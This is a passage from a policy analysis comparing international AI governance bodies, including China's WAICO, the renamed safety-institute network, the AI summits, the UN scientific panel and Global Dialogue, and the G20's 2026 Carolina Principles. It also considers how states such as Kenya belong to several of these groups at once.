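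The United States does not appear among the participants in either exercise. Its absence from the first, the language exercise, may not be due to the Trump administration, which took office in January 2025. The Australian account of that exercise first appeared on 10 February, so the testers had probably planned it under the previous administration.

Politics probably had more to do with the network's change of name. In June 2025 the United States renamed its own safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December the network met in San Diego and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain became coordinator of the network, which the United States had first chaired. UK AISI accurately describes the change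 as a new focus on the science of evaluation, but the members also dropped the word "safety" at a time when the United States, their most powerful member, disliked it.

The United States has withdrawn more from diplomacy than from technical work. It is still a member of the network, and the network's first best-practice guide builds on a document from the American standards agency. The guide, finished around the network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul, covers how to define an evaluation's purpose, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep useful logs. Washington's lack of enthusiasm still matters because most frontier developers are American, and only the American government could make them use a method that Britain coordinates, even a good one.

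The network also has no way to compel a developer to hand over a model, and China is outside it. WAICO does not test models yet. If its Council created a working group for testing, the two bodies would have the same task and might use different methods. A model that repeats Beijing's account of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown could do well on a Chinese test of "content safety" and badly on a test of factual accuracy, so each side might certify models that the other would fail.

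### The AI summits

China has been part of the AI summit series from the start. It signed the declaration at Bletchley Park in November 2023, along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The series is therefore an odd example of exclusion for the CGTN commentator Xu Ying to have chosen.

The May 2024 summit in Seoul produced the most specific promises. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu (now Z.AI), agreed to publish safety frameworks, to define what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Governments in Seoul also said they intended to create the safety-institute network. The summit series has also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by scientists, with an advisory panel of nominees from about 30 countries.

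The meetings have since become larger and less demanding. The United States refused to sign in Paris but accepted the vaguer New Delhi text. The Seoul promises are still useful, but each company sets its own thresholds and no government has agreed to enforce them.

| Group | Members | Admission | Main task | Powers | Outputs by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | 38 signatories | Any state may join | Capacity-building, matching users with suppliers, common approaches to standards | Council can vote by two-thirds; no known power over companies | Founding agreement and early meetings |
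| G7 Hiroshima process | 7 states and the EU | Closed; others may support it | Conduct of advanced AI developers | Voluntary code | Code of 2023; published company reports |
| OECD and GPAI | 44 countries at the 2024 merger | Members accept shared principles | Policy advice and evidence | Non-binding principles | AI principles, policy database, incident monitor |
| Safety-institute network | 9 states and the EU | Selective | Methods for testing advanced AI | None over developers | Three joint exercises; first best-practice guide |
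| AI summits | Varies; 86 countries signed in New Delhi | Host invites | Political agreement and company promises | None | Four summits; Seoul commitments; scientific report |
| UN track | All 193 UN members | Automatic for UN members | Scientific assessment and debate | No power to regulate AI | Panel of 40 experts; first Global Dialogue |

None of these groups can order a developer to delay a dangerous model. The Western-led ones are ahead of WAICO in producing methods and getting information from companies, partly because they started several years earlier.

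### Four states with a seat on both sides

None of WAICO's 37 named members is in the G7 or the OECD. Kenya is in the safety-institute network, and Brazil, Senegal and Serbia were in GPAI when it merged with the OECD's programme. Those four states are about 11 per cent of the named members. Counting Pax Silica would add Kazakhstan. Counting the Hiroshima Friends Group would probably raise the total further, but supporting a text is a much weaker tie than membership.

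Serbia hosted GPAI's ministers in Belgrade in December 2024 and signed the WAICO agreement 19 months later. Brazil accepted the OECD's AI principles in 2019, and both Brazil and Indonesia are candidates to join the OECD itself. Their governments evidently don't think WAICO membership rules out closer ties with the OECD.

The other 33 had no seat in the G7, the OECD partnership or the network, so WAICO did not draw them away from those groups. The overlap would matter more if current members of the Western-led groups began to join. Singapore, which is in both GPAI and the network, was still considering its invitation in September 2026. The European Commission, which China has also invited, had already signed up to Pax Silica for the whole EU, according to Zerkalo.

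A country like Kenya could benefit from belonging to both WAICO and the network. Suppose a Chinese company uses WAICO to offer the health ministry an assistant that advises nurses in Kiswahili. Kenya's evaluators could follow the network's guide, first deciding which errors would be dangerous and which test questions would reveal them. They would then run the Chinese assistant, an American rival and a free open-weight model under the same settings, keep the logs and compare the results. If the Chinese product did best, the ministry could buy it with some confidence. If it failed, Kenya could use the next WAICO meeting to warn 37 other governments that might also be offered it.

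Following several groups at once takes staff time. In July 2026 the UN's Global Dialogue met in Geneva, the network met in Seoul and WAICO's founders met in Shanghai. The United States can send a different team to each meeting, but Kenya probably has only a small group of officials who can follow technical discussions about AI. WAICO will also charge its members annual contributions.

Kenya's partners might trust it less, too. Canada's safety institute has argued that evaluators should be as open as they can but withhold sensitive material, such as test sets on biological or cyber attacks. If British or American testers feared that such material would reach Shanghai, they might stop sharing it with Kenya, which would remain a member but learn much less. Nobody has reported this happening, but American politicians already watch Kenya's relations with China closely. In 2025 Senator Jim Risch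 proposed a review of Kenya's status as a major non-NATO ally, partly because of those relations.

Kenya seems to gain more than it loses as long as neither side demands exclusivity. Public accounts of WAICO's agreement describe no restriction on members joining other groups.

### What Washington has offered instead

The United States has responded to Chinese AI diplomacy mainly by promoting exports of American AI products. The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, and the same day President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies can propose complete packages for foreign buyers, covering chips, data centres, models, security and applications. If the government selects a package, it can support the sale with diplomacy and federal financing such as loans and guarantees.

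Neither document could have been a reply to WAICO, because Li had not yet proposed it. But the export programme competes with WAICO's planned matching service more directly than anything the G7 or the safety institutes do. A health ministry with enough money for one system might receive a Chinese offer through WAICO and an American one with a loan attached. The ministry could benefit from having two sellers to bargain with.

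The administration used a section of the Action Plan on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies to tell American officials to promote innovation and American values in diplomatic and standards bodies and to resist authoritarian influence there. It listed the UN, the OECD and the G7 among the bodies that had proposed AI governance frameworks. It complained that too many such efforts had called for burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or had been influenced by Chinese companies that wanted to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. So Washington saw a problem with the Western-led groups as well as with China's role.

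Wong and Fedasiuk thought this wariness could do harm. In May 2026 they urged the United States to join and shape multilateral frameworks rather than treat every form of international intervention as a restriction on its sovereignty. Less than four months later, the United States did something close to that in the G20, a group of large economies that includes China.

G20 ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and issued a consensus statement on 2 September. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists its six themes: pro-innovation policy, technology for prosperity, workforce training, intellectual property, standards, and investment in industry and supply chains. The ministers also adopted *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026), which favour policies that speed up scientific work and encourage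 private investment. The principles are not binding. They recommend sector-specific rules and advise against creating new AI regulators, according to *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) calls the statement the beginnings of an American answer to WAICO, but that description is odd because China endorsed the statement. China also gave up very little by endorsing it. The advice about regulatory bodies seems to concern domestic regulators, and WAICO doesn't regulate anyone. China requires companies to register models before offering them to the public, which is not light regulation, so ministers presumably read the principles loosely.

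At the meeting, Vice Commerce Minister Jiang Chenghua repeated China's position. According to Yicai, Jiang called for an open and non-discriminatory system of standards, with the UN as the main channel, and said that open-source AI could help close the digital divide. Yicai's short account does not mention WAICO.

The G20's language on access is also quite close to WAICO's. In a text collected by the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto, G20 members promise to promote AI skills for people with less exposure to the subject and to support investment in connectivity, data and computing. They also recall the G20's 2019 AI principles, which draw on the OECD's. China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa had therefore all accepted OECD language on AI seven years before they signed the WAICO agreement, and the rules are compatible, at least on paper.

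Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that every G20 member had endorsed the 2026 principles. It is unclear whether that included South Africa, because Trump had said in November 2025 that the country would not be invited to the summit in the United States. WAICO's agreement includes South Africa as well as the governments that WAICO's critics most dislike. Excluding a large African democracy from an American forum makes China's promise to admit any state look better.

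### Whether it helps or drains the UN track

Both China and Guterres say the UN should be the central forum. The General Assembly set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in resolution 79/325, adopted on 26 August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. Governments then discuss the evidence in the Dialogue, which met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet in New York in 2027.

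By late 2026 the UN had appointed the panel and held one Dialogue, which is reasonable progress for the UN but has not settled much. TNW reported that at the Geneva meeting, Washington argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Beijing presented its cheap open-source models as a public good. Governments remain free to ignore the panel's warnings about growing dangers.

WAICO could help by doing practical work that the UN lacks the money to do. Guterres has set a $3 billion target for a Global Fund for AI, mainly to help developing countries build skills and obtain data and computing power. If WAICO trained officials from Lesotho or Togo and explained the panel's findings to them, those officials could contribute much more to the next Dialogue. Members could also jointly bring a Chinese draft to the UN, but many groups of states already prepare their positions together.

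WAICO could draw money and ministers' time away from the UN. China might pay for a centre in Shanghai with funds it could have given to the UN, where it would have less control over the spending. Nobody can know whether China would have given that money, and governments often prefer to spend aid in their own name. A minister who has flown to Shanghai in July may send a junior official to the next UN meeting. This would hurt the UN most if members treated WAICO's discussions as a substitute for the UN's, since 155 UN members have not signed the WAICO agreement.

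Morse and Keohane describe another risk in their account of NATO's 1999 war over Kosovo. By using force without a Security Council resolution, NATO set a precedent for bypassing the Council. Founding a civilian AI organization is lawful and far milder, but it also makes it easier for the next government to build something outside the UN when it finds the UN slow. The United States had done this before China, with Pax Silica in December 2025.

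For now, American opposition, which was clear in the February vote on the panel, harms the UN track more than WAICO does. WAICO's founders have at least promised to support the UN's work. The United States is one of the two leading AI powers, and a panel it rejects will struggle to get information from American companies, however many other governments attend the Dialogue.

A rival institution can sometimes improve the system around it. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling*, a later paper on Morse and Keohane's idea, argues that dissatisfied states prove they are serious by setting up a competing body, because doing so is costly. Cooperation suffers in the short run, but the established institutions may then offer concessions they would have refused before. One of the paper's cases is development finance, where China and its partners founded a new bank.

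If this happened in AI, Western governments might respond to WAICO by paying into the UN fund or by admitting more developing countries to the safety-institute network. The G20 made its promises on skills and computing less than seven weeks after the signing in Shanghai, but ministers had surely been negotiating parts of the text before then. The promises also contain no new money. The network had ten members in July 2026, the same number as in 2024, and Kenya was the only African member.
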